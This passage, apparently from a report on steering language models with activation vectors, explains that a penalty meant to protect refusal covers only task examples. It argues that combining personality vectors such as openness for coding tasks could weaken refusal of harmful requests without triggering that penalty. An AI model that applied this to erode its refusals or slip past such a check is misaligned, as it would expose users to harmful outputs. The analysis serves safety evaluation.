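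That penalty covers only examples from the task at hand. For coding and other reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues combine vectors for personality traits, including openness. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an openness vector made harmful answers more likely. A combination tuned for code could therefore weaken refusal without triggering the penalty, unless the developer added harmful requests and jailbreaks to the examples.
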